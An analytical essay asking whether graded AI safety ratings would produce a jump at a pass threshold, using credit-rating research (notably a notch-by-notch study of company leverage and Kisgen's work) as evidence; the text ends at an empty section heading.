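# Graded safety ratings of AI developers: a jump at the pass threshold or a gradual response, compared with credit ratings

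## Credit ratings, safety ratings, and what counts as a jump

A credit rating is an agency's published opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay, given on a letter scale of more than twenty grades from AAA to D. Lenders use these ratings to compare borrowers, including companies, cities and national governments. The most important dividing line on the scale separates "investment grade" borrowers from the "speculative grade" borrowers below it, because laws, investment contracts and market habit treat the two groups differently.

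Safety ratings are newer and less strictly defined than credit ratings. An outside body grades a developer of artificial intelligence (AI), or one of its models, on its safety practices or test results. If a law, an insurer or a large buyer ties consequences to a particular grade, that grade becomes a pass threshold, like investment grade for bonds. If the whole response from developers and customers occurs at that grade, a developer just below it has a strong reason to improve, while one well above it has almost none. If the response is spread over several grades, each step up brings some benefit. Credit markets offer decades of evidence on which pattern to expect, some of it surprising. For example, Wasserbacher and Spindler (2024), in *Credit Ratings*, found that the effect of a rating on company debt shifts gradually across the investment-grade line.

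### The rating scale and its notches

Three agencies dominate the credit rating business: S&P Global Ratings (with roughly half of the market), Moody's and Fitch. The S&P scale runs AAA, AA, A, BBB, BB, B, CCC, CC, C and D, where AAA means an extremely strong capacity to pay and D means default. S&P can add a plus or a minus to ratings from AA down to CCC, and the smallest step on the resulting scale is called a notch. A move from BBB to BBB- is one notch, and so is a move from BBB- to BB+, although the letter changes. A conversion table from the broker Schwab pairs S&P's BBB with Moody's Baa, and Moody's uses the numerals 1, 2 and 3 where S&P uses signs.

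Credit ratings rank borrowers by risk but don't measure how far apart they are. S&P Global Ratings' *Guide to Credit Rating Essentials* (2024) describes the grades as relative opinions, not exact probabilities of default, so each notch down does not necessarily add the same amount of risk. Defaults are concentrated near the bottom of the scale. Of the companies that defaulted in 2024 and had a rating at the start of the year, all but one were speculative grade, and 91.7% were rated CCC+ or lower before the default, according to S&P Global Ratings' *Default, Transition, and Recovery* (2025). CCC+ is six notches below BB+. Agencies may well have downgraded some of these companies as their troubles grew, which would raise the figure, but it is still little evidence that the danger starts at BB+ itself.

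The investment-grade line runs between BBB- and BB+ mostly because the users of ratings put it there. S&P Global Ratings explains that "investment grade" once meant bonds that bank regulators and market participants thought suitable for financial institutions to hold. From 1936, US federal rules barred banks from buying bonds below investment grade. In its guide, the agency still attributes the labels at BBB- and BB+ to "market participants". But the wording of its scale also changes at that point. In its rating definitions, S&P Global Ratings (2025) groups BB and everything below it as having "significant speculative characteristics".

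Two other features of credit ratings matter for the comparison with AI. Agencies rate both borrowers ("issuers") and individual bonds ("issues"), and a company's junior bonds typically get lower grades than its senior bonds, which have priority for repayment. Agencies also publish outlooks, which indicate where a rating may move over roughly the next two years for investment-grade borrowers and the next year for speculative-grade ones. Lenders can act on an outlook before the grade changes, which makes any comparison of behaviour before and after a downgrade less clear.

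Much of the credit evidence concerns leverage, which is a company's total debt divided by its total assets. A company with $1 billion of assets and $300 million of short-term and long-term debt has leverage of 30%. Other researchers divide debt by equity, or value the shares at market prices, so their figures are not directly comparable with these.

### Who asks for a rating, and who pays

A credit rating usually starts with a request from the company. Analysts make a first evaluation, meet the managers and study the business. A committee then votes on the grade, and the agency notifies the company, publishes the result and continues to monitor the company. The company pays the fee. Under this issuer-pays model, the agency can get information from management that outsiders lack, and it can publish the grade free of charge because it does not depend on subscription income.

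In a staff report, the US securities regulator, the SEC (2025), warns that an agency paid by the companies it rates may rate too generously to keep a client, and that companies can make this worse by shopping among agencies for the highest grade. Under the older investor-pays model, which was standard until the late 1960s, the readers of ratings pay instead. This also creates conflicts of interest, because a big subscriber may hold bonds that would gain from an upgrade, or may want new bonds to carry low grades so that they yield more. The SEC staff also see more investors commissioning private ratings, sometimes to determine how much capital they themselves must hold, and those investors would also like high grades.

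Because issuers pay for their ratings, companies choose whether to have one, and most do not. In Wasserbacher and Spindler's sample of 57,832 yearly observations of North American companies from 2005 to 2015, only 26% had a rating. Comparing rated companies with unrated ones therefore differs from comparing companies one notch apart, and only the second comparison can reveal a jump at a threshold.

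### Grades, certificates and audit reports for AI

Here, a safety rating means a rating by a third party. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) distinguishes third-party evaluation from evaluation by the developer itself (first-party) or by its contractors (second-party), and attributes the strength of third-party evaluation partly to the lack of commercial or contractual ties to the developer. By that standard, a credit agency paid by the issuer it rates would hardly qualify. Comparing the two kinds of rating therefore requires a looser meaning of "third party", an outside body that reaches its own judgement whoever pays the fee.

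Outside bodies grade different things. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) proposes grades from A ("gold standard") to F ("substandard") for a developer's safety framework, the policy that sets out how the developer will look for catastrophic risks and which safeguards it will apply at each level of capability. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores these frameworks one criterion at a time and publishes the reason for every score. *AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026) grades a product, giving one released version of an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own, between 0 and 7 stripes. To get more than two stripes, an agent must show safety behaviour in actual runs, not just in documents. The scale is a proposal, and its levels have not yet been validated. The split between policies and products resembles the one between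 issuers and issues in credit ratings, because a developer with a careful policy can still release a weak agent.

A grade places a developer on an ordered scale, whereas a pass/fail certificate has only two values and doesn't rank developers within either. An audit report need not place the developer on a scale at all. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit as a systematic examination of an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims against evidence. Its proposed report contains the scope and its exclusions, the auditor's level of confidence, the conclusions and the reasoning for them, recommendations, and documentation. The board would receive the full report and the public a summary.

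In their proposal, Brundage and colleagues describe four AI Assurance Levels, which grade the audit rather than the developer's safety, although they look like safety ratings. The levels range from a review of one system over a few weeks to continuous verification designed to catch deliberate deception. A level 3 audit is more thorough than a level 1 audit, but the auditor may have concluded, with high confidence, that the developer's safeguards are very poor. A buyer who set a pass threshold at level 3 would be requiring a certain kind of audit and would learn nothing directly about safety.

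Credit ratings involve much less checking than this. S&P Global Ratings states that it "does not perform an audit" and does not independently verify the information it receives. For AI, some writers want short ratings that are still based on inspection. Langenbucher (2026), in *AI Gatekeepers*, suggests that the private bodies that monitor or certify compliance disclose their testing methods in aggregate and issue "compact certifications or scores" for individual firms.

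Distinguishing a jump at the pass threshold from a gradual response requires a scale with several grades on each side of the threshold. A certificate allows only one comparison, between pass and fail, with no neighbouring steps to compare it with. An audit report has no ordered steps at all. Even when a scale has enough grades, a user can ignore the extra ones, as a bank does when it checks only whether a bond is investment grade and so treats twenty-odd credit grades as pass or fail.

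### A definition of a jump

Number the notches upward from the worst, and let r(k) be the average response at notch k. The response might be the percentage of large customers willing to buy from a developer with that grade. The change from the previous notch is

d(k) = r(k) − r(k − 1).

A threshold at notch T produces a jump if d(T) is far larger in absolute value than d at the notches on either side. The response is gradual if d is similar across several neighbouring notches, including T.

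Suppose a scale has five notches and notch 4 is the lowest that passes. The four invented series below all start at 10 and end at 30.

| Series | r at notches 1 to 5 | d at notches 2 to 5 | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp | 10, 12, 14, 28, 30 | 2, 2, 14, 2 | Jump at the threshold |
| Even | 10, 15, 20, 25, 30 | 5, 5, 5, 5 | Gradual response |
| Bent | 10, 12, 14, 22, 30 | 2, 2, 8, 8 | Steeper slope, no jump |
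| Displaced | 10, 12, 14, 16, 30 | 2, 2, 2, 14 | Jump one notch above the threshold |

In the sharp series, the step onto notch 4 is seven times as large as each neighbouring step and makes up 70% of the total rise. In the even series, it is the same size as its neighbours and makes up 25%. Subtracting the average of the failing notches from the average of the passing ones obscures this difference, because the gap is large in both series (17 in the sharp one and 12.5 in the even one). A large gap between "pass" and "fail" is therefore not evidence of a jump.

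There is no natural cutoff for how much larger than its neighbours a step must be to count as "far larger". A step seven times as large is a clear case, but one only one and a half times as large would be hard to tell from noise in most real data. The ratio can also be misleading when the neighbouring steps are close to zero, since a change of 0.3 among changes of 0.01 is thirty times as large and still may not matter. A useful report of a jump gives the size of the step in its own units, the size of the neighbouring steps, and the uncertainty in each.

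### Cases that strain the definition

The bent series shows why the step at the threshold has to be compared with the steps on both sides of it. The step onto notch 4 is four times as large as the one before it, so an analyst who compared only those two would report a jump. But the next step is just as large. The slope changes at the threshold, and each further notch is worth more than the notches below it. That change may be an important fact about a rating system, but a developer gains no more by crossing the threshold than by moving up the next notch.

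The displaced series has a real jump, but it is not at the official threshold. Customers might want a margin of safety and refuse any developer that has barely passed. They might also follow their own rules, as institutional investors do when they use ratings to set their own thresholds for credit risk, which S&P Global Ratings notes is common. Someone who tested only the official boundary would find a step of 2 and conclude that nothing happens, so it makes sense to check a few notches on each side before ruling out a jump.

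Because r(k) is an average, it can rise gradually even when each customer has a private threshold. Suppose 10% of customers buy whatever the grade, and four further groups of 5% each insist on at least notch 2, 3, 4 and 5 respectively. This produces exactly the even series, although every customer who cares about the grade switches abruptly from no to yes. We therefore can't infer from a gradual group response how any one customer behaves.

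Pooling notches into letter grades is the most misleading case. For example, suppose the response is 10 at every notch of B and 30 at every notch of A, and rises evenly in between, with 10, 14 and 18 for BB-, BB and BB+, then 22, 26 and 30 for BBB-, BBB and BBB+. The step at the investment-grade boundary is 4, the same as the two steps on either side of it. With equally many companies at each notch, the letter averages are 10 for B, 14 for BB, 26 for BBB and 30 for A, so the changes between them are 4, 12 and 4. If a study publishes only these averages, its readers will see a jump at the boundary three times the size of the neighbouring changes, even though the jump results entirely from the grouping.

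This happens with real data. When Wasserbacher and Spindler estimated the effect of each broad letter on leverage, it was about zero for BBB and more than 10 percentage points for BB, which looks abrupt; across the individual notches the change turned out to be gradual. The plain averages in their sample make a good exercise too:

| Letter | Mean leverage (%) | Change from the letter above (points) |
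|---|---|---|
| AAA | 17.8 | |
| AA | 20.5 | 2.7 |
| A | 26.9 | 6.4 |
| BBB | 28.9 | 2.0 |
| BB | 34.0 | 5.1 |
| B | 44.9 | 10.9 |
| CCC | 45.5 | 0.6 |

The change across the investment-grade boundary is 5.1 points, well above the change before it but less than half the change after it, so it is not a jump by the definition above. If there is a jump anywhere, it is near the border between BB and B. Ratings pooled by letter cannot show exactly where, or whether the jump would still appear if each notch were examined separately.

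These averages also don't show what ratings cause. Agencies consider a company's debt when they set its grade, so heavily indebted companies would cluster in the low grades even if no manager or lender ever looked at a rating. The definition works whether r(k) is a raw average or an estimated effect that adjusts for other differences between companies. These can give different answers, so anyone who claims a jump should state which one they used.

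### Whose response, and what kind

Defining "response" requires two further choices. The first is whose response to count. When a company is close to a downgrade, it may decide to borrow less, which is a response by the rated party, or its lenders may refuse to lend, which is a response by its customers in a loose sense. The balance sheet shows less debt either way. In their review of earlier work, Wasserbacher and Spindler describe a study of companies rated B-, which avoided new debt. The researchers suspected that these companies had lost access to the debt market rather than that their managers had chosen to be careful.

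The other choice is whether to measure a quantity such as leverage, a price such as the interest rate on a new bond, or access to particular investors. The interest rate generally rises as creditworthiness falls, whereas a fund's rules may either permit it to hold a bond or forbid it. SEC staff note that investment contracts and bond indices commonly require ratings from named agencies, and that index funds buy what the index includes. If such a rule also sets a minimum grade, a one-notch change across that grade opens or closes access to that fund. The company's interest rate does not have to change as sharply, because other lenders may be willing to step in at slightly worse terms, and its total debt may change even less.

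The same separation applies to AI developers. Brundage and colleagues expect credible audits to help developers compete for government and corporate contracts and to give insurers the data they need to offer cover. A safety grade could work through the same channels, so a grade below the threshold might shut a developer out of a tender (access), raise its insurance premium (price) and reduce its sales (quantity). Other parties make those decisions, but the developer might also respond by spending more on safeguards or delaying a release to win the grade back. Each of these outcomes has its own r(k), so one can jump at the threshold while all the others respond gradually.

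## The study that found a gradual effect on company debt

In a June 2024 paper, Wasserbacher and Spindler estimated how much a company's credit rating raises or lowers its debt at every notch on the S&P scale. EconPapers, an index of economics research, lists the study as a working paper.

Wasserbacher and Spindler used 57,832 observations from 2005 to 2015, taken from Compustat, a database of company accounts. Each observation is one company's accounts for one year. They left out financial companies, public bodies, companies with negative equity and those with sales or assets below $1 million.

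Highly rated companies differ from poorly rated ones in size, industry, profits and much else, and any of these could affect how much they borrow. To separate the rating's effect from that of these differences, Wasserbacher and Spindler used 1,840 other variables, called covariates. Most are accounting items such as inventory, property and research spending, in dollars and as shares of assets and of sales. Others include the company's industry, auditor and home country. Wasserbacher and Spindler say they removed all liabilities, interest expenses and other debt-related items, because an algorithm could otherwise have calculated the company's debt from them.

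### How double machine learning works

Double machine learning estimates the effect of one variable on another when many other variables might influence both. In this study it has three steps:

1. Predict each company's leverage from the covariates, and subtract the prediction from its actual leverage.
2. Predict from the same covariates how likely the company is to have the rating in question, and subtract that probability from 1 if it has the rating or from 0 if it does not.
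3. Regress the leverage left over from step 1 on the rating left over from step 2. The slope is the estimated effect of the rating.

If u is the leftover leverage and v the leftover rating, the estimated effect θ is

θ = Σ(u × v) / Σ(v²),

where the sums run over all company-years. As an invented example, take two companies that each have a predicted leverage of 27% and a predicted 10% chance of being rated BB+. One is rated BB+ and has leverage of 33%, so u is 6 points and v is 0.9. The other is not rated BB+ and has leverage of 26%, so u is −1 and v is −0.1. With only these two companies, θ would be (5.4 + 0.1) / (0.81 + 0.01), or about 6.7 percentage points.

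Small errors in either of the two separate predictions have almost no influence on θ, and the estimate remains sound if at least one of the predictions is good enough. A single machine learning model of leverage that included the rating and all the covariates would be simpler, but such models shrink or drop variables that add little to the prediction. If large companies tend to have good ratings, the estimated effect of the rating might then include the effect of size, or the reverse.

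Wasserbacher and Spindler made both predictions with random forests, which average the results of many decision trees (here 500). They divided the data into five parts and made predictions for each part using forests trained on the other four, so that a forest could not succeed by memorising the companies. The leverage forest explained about 53% of the variation in leverage in data not used to train it. The rating forest correctly predicted whether a company had a rating 87% of the time, compared with 74% for always guessing "unrated".

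Even so, θ is a causal effect only if ratings are as good as randomly assigned among companies with the same covariates.

### The average effect of having a rating

In the main estimate, having any rating raised leverage by 8.8 percentage points, which is 41% of the sample's average leverage of 21.2%. The raw gap between rated and unrated companies was 15.8 points, so the covariates accounted for a little under half of it.

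This result agrees well with *Does the Source of Capital Affect Capital Structure?* (Faulkender and Petersen, 2006), which found that companies with a rating had 35% more debt than similar companies without one. That paper measured debt against the market value of the company. Measured the same way, Wasserbacher and Spindler's estimate is 6.6 points, or 32% of the average. Faulkender and Petersen used a rating as a sign that a company can sell bonds to the public. Companies without that access depend on banks and other private lenders, which may limit how much they can borrow.

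In an earlier version of the study, which is more useful for judging the causal claim, Faulkender and Petersen (2003) estimated the effect at 6.8 points after controlling for size, type of assets, risk and other characteristics. When they compared each company with itself in years with and without a rating, the estimate fell to 4.6 points. They also used instrumental variables, factors that make a rating more likely but should not affect how much debt a company wants, such as membership of the S&P 500 share index. These gave estimates of 6.1 to 6.7 points.

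Controlling for stable differences between companies therefore removed about a third of the effect. Wasserbacher and Spindler's method does not control for these differences, because none of its covariates identifies an individual company. For example, a company whose founding family has always disliked debt might have both low leverage and a high rating for that reason, and their estimate could wrongly count the low leverage as an effect of the rating.

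The average also combines two very different effects. When Wasserbacher and Spindler split the ratings into two groups, the effect was −0.3 points for investment grade, which is indistinguishable from zero, and 10.5 points for speculative grade.

### The estimates notch by notch

The table gives the estimates around the investment-grade boundary, in percentage points of leverage relative to having no rating. The changes in the last column come from the unrounded estimates, and a positive change means more debt at the lower grade.

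| Rating | Effect on leverage | Standard error | Change from the notch above |
|---|---|---|---|
| A- | −1.2 | 0.3 | |
| BBB+ | −1.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| BBB | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.3 |
| BBB- | −1.1 | 0.3 | −1.2 |
| BB+ | 1.1 | 0.4 | 2.2 |
| BB | 2.4 | 0.4 | 1.3 |
| BB- | 5.7 | 0.4 | 3.3 |
| B+ | 10.1 | 0.4 | 4.4 |
| B | 10.7 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| B- | 11.3 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

These estimates show no jump at the investment-grade boundary, between BBB- and BB+. The step there is 2.2 points, somewhat larger than the steps on either side, but the steps from BB to BB- and from BB- to B+ are both larger. Leverage rises by 11.2 points between BBB- and B+, and only about a fifth of that rise happens at the boundary. Near the top of the scale, the step from AA (−5.5 points) to AA- (−1.7 points) is also larger than the boundary step.

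"Gradual" describes the rest of the scale less accurately. About 70% of the rise between BBB- and B+ comes in the two steps from BB to B+, after which the effect almost levels off. Wasserbacher and Spindler call the increase from BB- to B+ "immediate and not gradual". At 4.4 points, this step is seven times as large as the next step down the scale but only a third larger than the step before it, so it looks more like the end of a steep stretch than an isolated jump. Wasserbacher and Spindler suggest that companies just below investment grade may keep their debt low because they hope to return to it, while companies further down have stopped trying. If so, the boundary does matter to managers, but its influence extends over several notches.

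These steps are more uncertain than the table suggests. Wasserbacher and Spindler tested whether each notch differs from having no rating, not whether it differs from the next notch. If we treat the estimates as independent, which is only approximately true, the 95% range for the boundary step is about 1.1 to 3.2 points. The range for the next step, from BB+ to BB, is about 0.2 to 2.3 points, so we can't tell from the data which step is larger.

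Even these ranges may be too narrow, because the same companies appear year after year and a company's debt one year is a good guide to its debt the next. When Faulkender and Petersen corrected for this in their own data, their standard errors more than doubled. Wasserbacher and Spindler mention no such correction. If their standard errors are too small by the same factor, the boundary step could be anything from about zero to 4.4 points, which would still rule out a very large jump but not a moderate one.

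### How pooling the notches creates a jump

Wasserbacher and Spindler ran the same analysis with the ratings in two groups, in broad letters and in single notches. The apparent effect of crossing the boundary shrinks each time the scale becomes finer:

| Scale | Last group above the boundary | First group below it | Apparent step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two groups | Investment grade: −0.3 | Speculative grade: 10.5 | 10.8 |
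| Letters | BBB: −0.1 | BB: 5.1 | 5.2 |
| Notches | BBB-: −1.1 | BB+: 1.1 | 2.2 |

The letter estimates look like a jump because the effect barely changes between A and BBB and then rises by 5.2 points at BB. But much of that rise comes from companies well below the boundary, because the BB group includes BB-, which is three notches below it and has more companies than either BB or BB+. The effect also rises by another 7.9 points from BB to B, which doesn't cross the boundary, so the 5.2-point rise should be interpreted with caution.

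BB on its own has an effect of only 5.1 percentage points. The paper's abstract may give the impression of a larger effect for BB, because it describes the effect as positive from BB onwards, "exceeding 10 percentage points". The effect does exceed 10 points for B and the non-default grades below it, and for the speculative grades taken together.

The pooled estimates are also oddly high. The estimate for a whole letter would normally fall within the range of the estimates for its notches. For B it is 13.0 points, but the three notches range from 10.1 to 11.3. The BB estimate of 5.1 is within the range of its notches but above their average of 3.4, weighted by company-years. The estimate for speculative grade as a whole is 10.5 points, also above the weighted average of its letters, which is 8.7.

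The discrepancy may come from how the method handles several ratings. It estimates the effect of one rating at a time and adds the other ratings to the covariates, so that when it estimates the effect of B+, for instance, the forests can separate B- companies from unrated ones. However, each split in a tree considers only 50 of more than 1,800 covariates, so the forests will rarely use the variable for any single notch. Some B and B- companies may therefore end up in the comparison group for B+ and make its effect look smaller than it is. Wasserbacher and Spindler do not discuss the discrepancy, and other explanations are possible. Whatever the cause, grouping the ratings differently changes the estimates by as much as 2.5 points, which is more than the whole step at the boundary.

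### Checks on the result

Wasserbacher and Spindler repeated the analysis on 32,162 company-years from 2000 to 2004. The effect of having any rating was 9.6 points, close to the original 8.8, and it again rose gradually across the BB notches. This is good evidence that the general pattern does not depend on the financial crisis or the low interest rates that followed.

In the main sample, BBB- companies have less debt than BBB companies, but this difference disappeared in the 2000 to 2004 sample. Wasserbacher and Spindler had tentatively suggested that companies at risk of losing investment grade borrow less as a precaution, and after the second result they concluded that they had been right not to build a theory on the difference. Their suggestion would fit Kisgen's earlier finding that companies close to a rating change issue less debt, although Kemper and Rao later found little support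 for that finding.

This dip also matters for the boundary, because the 2.2-point step is measured from BBB-. Measured from BBB, the effect rises by only 0.9 points over the two notches to BB+. The modest step at the boundary may therefore partly reflect an unusually low estimate just above it.

In another check, they added interest coverage to the covariates. Agencies are widely believed to rely on this ratio of a company's earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortisation (EBITDA) to its interest expenses. The effect of having any rating fell to 7.3 points. The step between the letters BBB and BB fell from 5.2 to 4.5 points, and the notches kept almost the same pattern. Interest expenses depend heavily on how much a company owes, so the small change in the pattern is reassuring.

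They also replaced the random forests with other algorithms, which gave effects between 8.8 and 9.4 points. But they report this check only for the effect of having any rating, so we don't know whether the notch estimates depend on the algorithm.

None of these checks can solve the problem that agencies often disagree. Wasserbacher and Spindler used only S&P's ratings, and note that up to half of rated companies have different ratings from different agencies, usually one notch apart. Moody's may rate a company speculative grade when S&P rates it BBB-, and some investors may treat it as speculative grade. Suppose that, because of Moody's ratings, investors treated a quarter of S&P's BBB- companies as speculative grade and a quarter of its BB+ companies as investment grade. A real jump of 4 points would then appear as only 2 points in an analysis using S&P's ratings. Wasserbacher and Spindler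 respond by repeating the analysis with broader rating groups, but that can't recover a jump that has been blurred across neighbouring notches. A better test would use only the companies on which the agencies agree.

### Does debt cause the rating?

The most serious objection to the causal claim is that debt also affects ratings, a problem that double machine learning does not solve. Suppose two companies have the same assets, sales and profits, but one owes twice as much and has a lower rating because of it. That company would have more debt and a worse rating than predicted, and the extra debt would be counted as an effect of the rating. Adding more covariates of the same kind would not help, because the companies differ only in their debt, which is the outcome.

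Huang, Ozel and Wang (2025) provide direct evidence of how closely ratings depend on debt. Their paper, *The Determinants and Consequences of Financial Thresholds in Credit Ratings*, analysed more than 20,000 S&P reports on US companies from 2008 to 2020. In 75% of its reports, S&P now publishes a level of debt, relative to EBITDA or cash flow, at which it might lower the company's rating or outlook. These limits are stricter for companies with higher ratings, and the rating alone explains nearly half of the variation in the limits on debt relative to EBITDA. If the limits loosen a little with each lower grade, they could by themselves produce a gradual rise in leverage.

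S&P doesn't automatically downgrade companies that breach the limits. Huang and colleagues found that about 32% of breaches were followed by a downgrade or a worse outlook within 12 months, compared with 18% of all company-years. Companies still try to avoid breaches. Their debt ratios cluster just inside the published limits, but not around artificial limits that the researchers constructed from industry and rating averages. Companies close to their limits also later issued less debt, especially if they were speculative grade.

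S&P lowers ratings because of debt, and companies also limit their debt to avoid a lower rating. If a company has low debt and a BBB- rating, an estimate based on its current rating can't show whether it borrowed less to protect that rating or received the rating because its debt was already low.

The published limits themselves probably did not create the pattern that Wasserbacher and Spindler found, because the pattern was already there in the 2000 to 2004 data, and fewer than 4% of S&P's reports contained such limits between 2001 and 2006. The objection remains, though, since S&P used debt ratios in its ratings long before it published the limits.

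Wasserbacher and Spindler acknowledge that ratings very probably reflect expectations about a company, including its future leverage, and leave it to later research to separate these expectations from the effect of ratings on leverage. Their design makes this harder because leverage, rating and covariates all come from the same year. Although they decided to remove debt-related covariates, they kept long-term debt issuance and changes in short-term debt. If a company issues bonds that year because of its rating, controlling for the bond issue removes part of the effect they want to measure. Covariates from the previous year, including that year's leverage, would have been safer.

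These problems cast more doubt on the size of the estimated effect than on its gradual shape. Suppose S&P's use of debt in its ratings adds 2 points of leverage at every notch. Subtracting 2 points from every step would make the causal effect of ratings much smaller, and in places negative, but the boundary step would still differ from its neighbours by the same amount. Debt's influence on ratings could hide a jump only if it were unusually weak or strong at exactly the investment-grade line.

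The difference in debt between BBB- and BB+ companies could be small even if companies abruptly lose access to credit at BB+. Because so many rules and contracts depend on investment grade, Huang and colleagues treat BBB- as a rating at which S&P may be especially concerned about its reputation. If S&P required unusually low debt for a BBB- rating, that alone would leave BB+ companies with noticeably more debt than BBB- companies. Some lenders might also refuse to lend to BB+ companies, which would reduce those companies' debt. The two effects could largely cancel out.

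The study supports the claim that, among North American companies in these years, leverage adjusted for the covariates did not rise much more at the investment-grade boundary than at nearby notches, and rose most between BB and B+. It is much weaker evidence that ratings caused these differences, and it can't rule out a moderate jump in companies' willingness to borrow or lenders' willingness to lend.

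## Evidence of a jump at the investment-grade boundary

Total debt builds up over many years, so it is slow to reflect how companies and lenders respond to a rating. Other researchers have studied things that can change within weeks or months, such as new borrowing, bond prices and who sells a bond after a downgrade. Many found that the investment-grade line matters a great deal, but fewer compared it with the notches next to it, which is necessary to test for a jump.

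### New borrowing near a rating change

Kisgen (2006), in *Credit ratings and capital structure*, argued that a rating change brings a company distinct costs or benefits, which managers consider when choosing between issuing debt and issuing shares. His sample had 12,336 company-years from 1986 to 2001. He used plus and minus signs to identify companies that might be worried about their rating. A company rated BBB- is one notch from falling to the BB category and one rated BB+ is one notch from rising to BBB, while a company rated plain BB is two notches from changing category in either direction. Companies with a plus or minus issued less debt relative to equity than companies without one, by about 0.5% to 1% of assets.

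Later researchers found the same pattern elsewhere. Gomes reproduced it in a student thesis with 14,037 company-years from 2001 to 2017. In *Essays in Corporate Finance*, Karagodsky (2017) found that among US companies with a plus or minus grade, privately owned ones held back debt issuance by 4.5 percentage points more than public ones. He attributes this to investors knowing less about private companies and so relying more on their ratings.

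These results concern letter boundaries in general, including the investment-grade line. Companies rated A- or B+ also count as close to a change, so the average doesn't show whether BBB- and BB+ companies held back more than the others.

Kemper and Rao (2013), in *Do Credit Ratings Really Affect Capital Structure?*, tested this with about 16,000 company-years from 1986 to 2009. They reproduced Kisgen's overall result, but when they split the companies by letter rating, only those rated B limited their borrowing, and that effect came from the companies rated B-. Companies on the edge of investment grade were no more cautious about borrowing than others. They concluded that ratings are not a first-order concern in companies' financing decisions.

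This is the best reason to doubt that managers treat the investment-grade line as special, but the test is weak. Splitting the sample leaves fewer companies in each group, which makes an effect as small as 0.5% of assets easy to miss. The plus and minus signs are also a crude measure of how worried managers are. A BBB- company with a positive outlook probably expects an upgrade, yet it counts as being on the verge of speculative grade.

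### Borrowing after a downgrade

In *Do Firms Target Credit Ratings or Leverage Levels?*, Kisgen (2009) examined how companies raise money after their rating changes. In the year after a downgrade, companies issued less net debt relative to net equity than other companies did, by about 1.5% to 2.0% of assets. The effect was larger when the downgrade took a company into speculative grade, and such companies were about twice as likely as others to reduce their debt. It was also larger when the downgrade affected access to commercial paper, which is short-term debt sold to investors, so the investment-grade line was not the only one that mattered. Upgrades had no effect on later borrowing, which suggested to Kisgen that companies aim for a minimum rating and care little about exceeding it.

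"Twice as likely" compares these companies with other companies in general, not with those downgraded one notch just above or just below the investment-grade boundary. The companies may also have reduced their debt because lenders left. The result for upgrades is some evidence against this, since companies that had been short of lenders should borrow more when an upgrade brings lenders back.

### Two changes in how Moody's counted debt

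Downgraded companies are usually in financial trouble, which affects their borrowing whatever their rating. A cleaner test needs an event that changes a company's position on the rating scale but not its finances. Moody's has provided two such events by changing how it measures debt.

When Moody's assesses a company's leverage (debt divided by the sum of debt and equity), it adjusts the published accounts, for example by counting leased equipment or a pension shortfall as debt. Kisgen (2012), in *The Real and Financial Effects of Credit Ratings*, studied these adjustments, which raised leverage by 8.1 percentage points on average. If Moody's increases the adjustment, the company moves closer to a downgrade even though it owes no more than before.

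Kisgen used 2,978 company-years from 2005 to 2009 to estimate how these changes affected borrowing in the following year. Leaving out the control variables, his estimate was

change in debt issuance = −0.10 × M − 0.66 × M × N,

where debt issuance is a percentage of assets, M is the increase in Moody's adjustment in percentage points, and N is 1 for companies rated BBB, BBB-, BB+ or BB and 0 for all others. If Moody's added 2 points to a company's leverage, a company far from the investment-grade line would issue about 0.2% of assets less debt and one near the line about 1.5% less. In a stricter version of the test, the response far from the line was indistinguishable from zero, while the extra response near it remained about as large. The results were also similar when Kisgen counted only BBB- and BB+ as near the line.

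Some of these adjustments may have reflected real changes in a company's health, so Kisgen repeated the test for 2006 alone. Moody's revised its methods for pensions, leases and hybrid securities in February of that year. The response was again concentrated near the line. In the clearest case, the pension change, Moody's began to treat part of a company's pension shortfall as equity, having previously counted all of it as debt. Among companies with large shortfalls, those whose adjusted leverage fell substantially later issued about 6% more debt, as a percentage of capital, and their assets grew about 9% more. But this comparison didn't separate companies near the line from the rest.

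I think the overall pattern is a peak around the boundary, because the companies that react most are on both sides of it. This is good evidence that managers care about the boundary, but it does not show that behaviour changes abruptly between BBB- and BB+. Kisgen also found stronger reactions among companies whose loan contracts tie the interest rate to the rating. In his example of such a contract, the company pays an extra 0.1 percentage points when its rating falls from A- to BBB+, two notches above the investment-grade boundary.

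The second event was a change in July 2013 to how Moody's treated preferred stock, which pays a fixed dividend like a bond but can't force a company into default. Moody's had counted it as half debt and half equity, but began to count it entirely as equity for companies below investment grade. According to the McCombs School of Business's *Credit Ratings Can Shape Corporate Financial Decisions*, Cesare Fracassi and Gregory Weitzner compared the 44 below-investment-grade companies that had preferred stock with the rest of a group of 475. The average leverage of the 44, as Moody's measured it, fell overnight from 61.9% to 57.1%, equivalent to about one rating notch. During the rest of 2013, they raised their actual leverage by 3.1 percentage points more than the other companies did, and expanded their assets and equipment by 8%.

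All of these companies were already rated below investment grade, so the study can't show whether there is a jump at the boundary. It does show that ratings influence borrowing within speculative grade. This fits a gradual response better than one in which only the investment-grade boundary matters, although an average over 44 companies may hide a stronger reaction among those rated BB+.

### The effect of a label on yields

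A bond's yield is the annual return a buyer gets at the current price, so it shows what investors charge the company for new debt. Yields also reflect the risk of default, so to isolate the effect of the rating, researchers need a case where the rules change but that risk does not.

In February 2003, the SEC recognised a fourth rating agency, Dominion Bond Rating Service (DBRS). The companies it rated were no safer than before, but their DBRS ratings now counted for regulatory purposes. In *Do Regulations Based on Credit Ratings Affect a Firm's Cost of Capital?*, Kisgen and Strahan (2010) found that bond yields then moved in the direction of the DBRS rating. A DBRS rating one notch higher than those of the other recognised agencies was associated with a fall in yield of 0.39 percentage points. The effect came from companies that DBRS rated more favourably than its competitors did, as one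 would expect if investors used the new rating to satisfy a rule. But 0.39 points is an average per notch, so it doesn't show how much larger the step at the investment-grade line is than the others.

Private rules can have a similar effect. In 2005, Lehman Brothers redefined its bond indices, which moved some bonds on which the agencies disagreed from high yield to investment grade. The bonds' legal status stayed the same, and their ratings did not improve. Chen, Lookman and colleagues (2014), in *Rating-Based Investment Practices and Bond Market Segmentation*, found that the bonds' yields fell by an abnormal 0.21 percentage points, so the index label itself was worth money to the borrowers.

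### Access to different groups of investors

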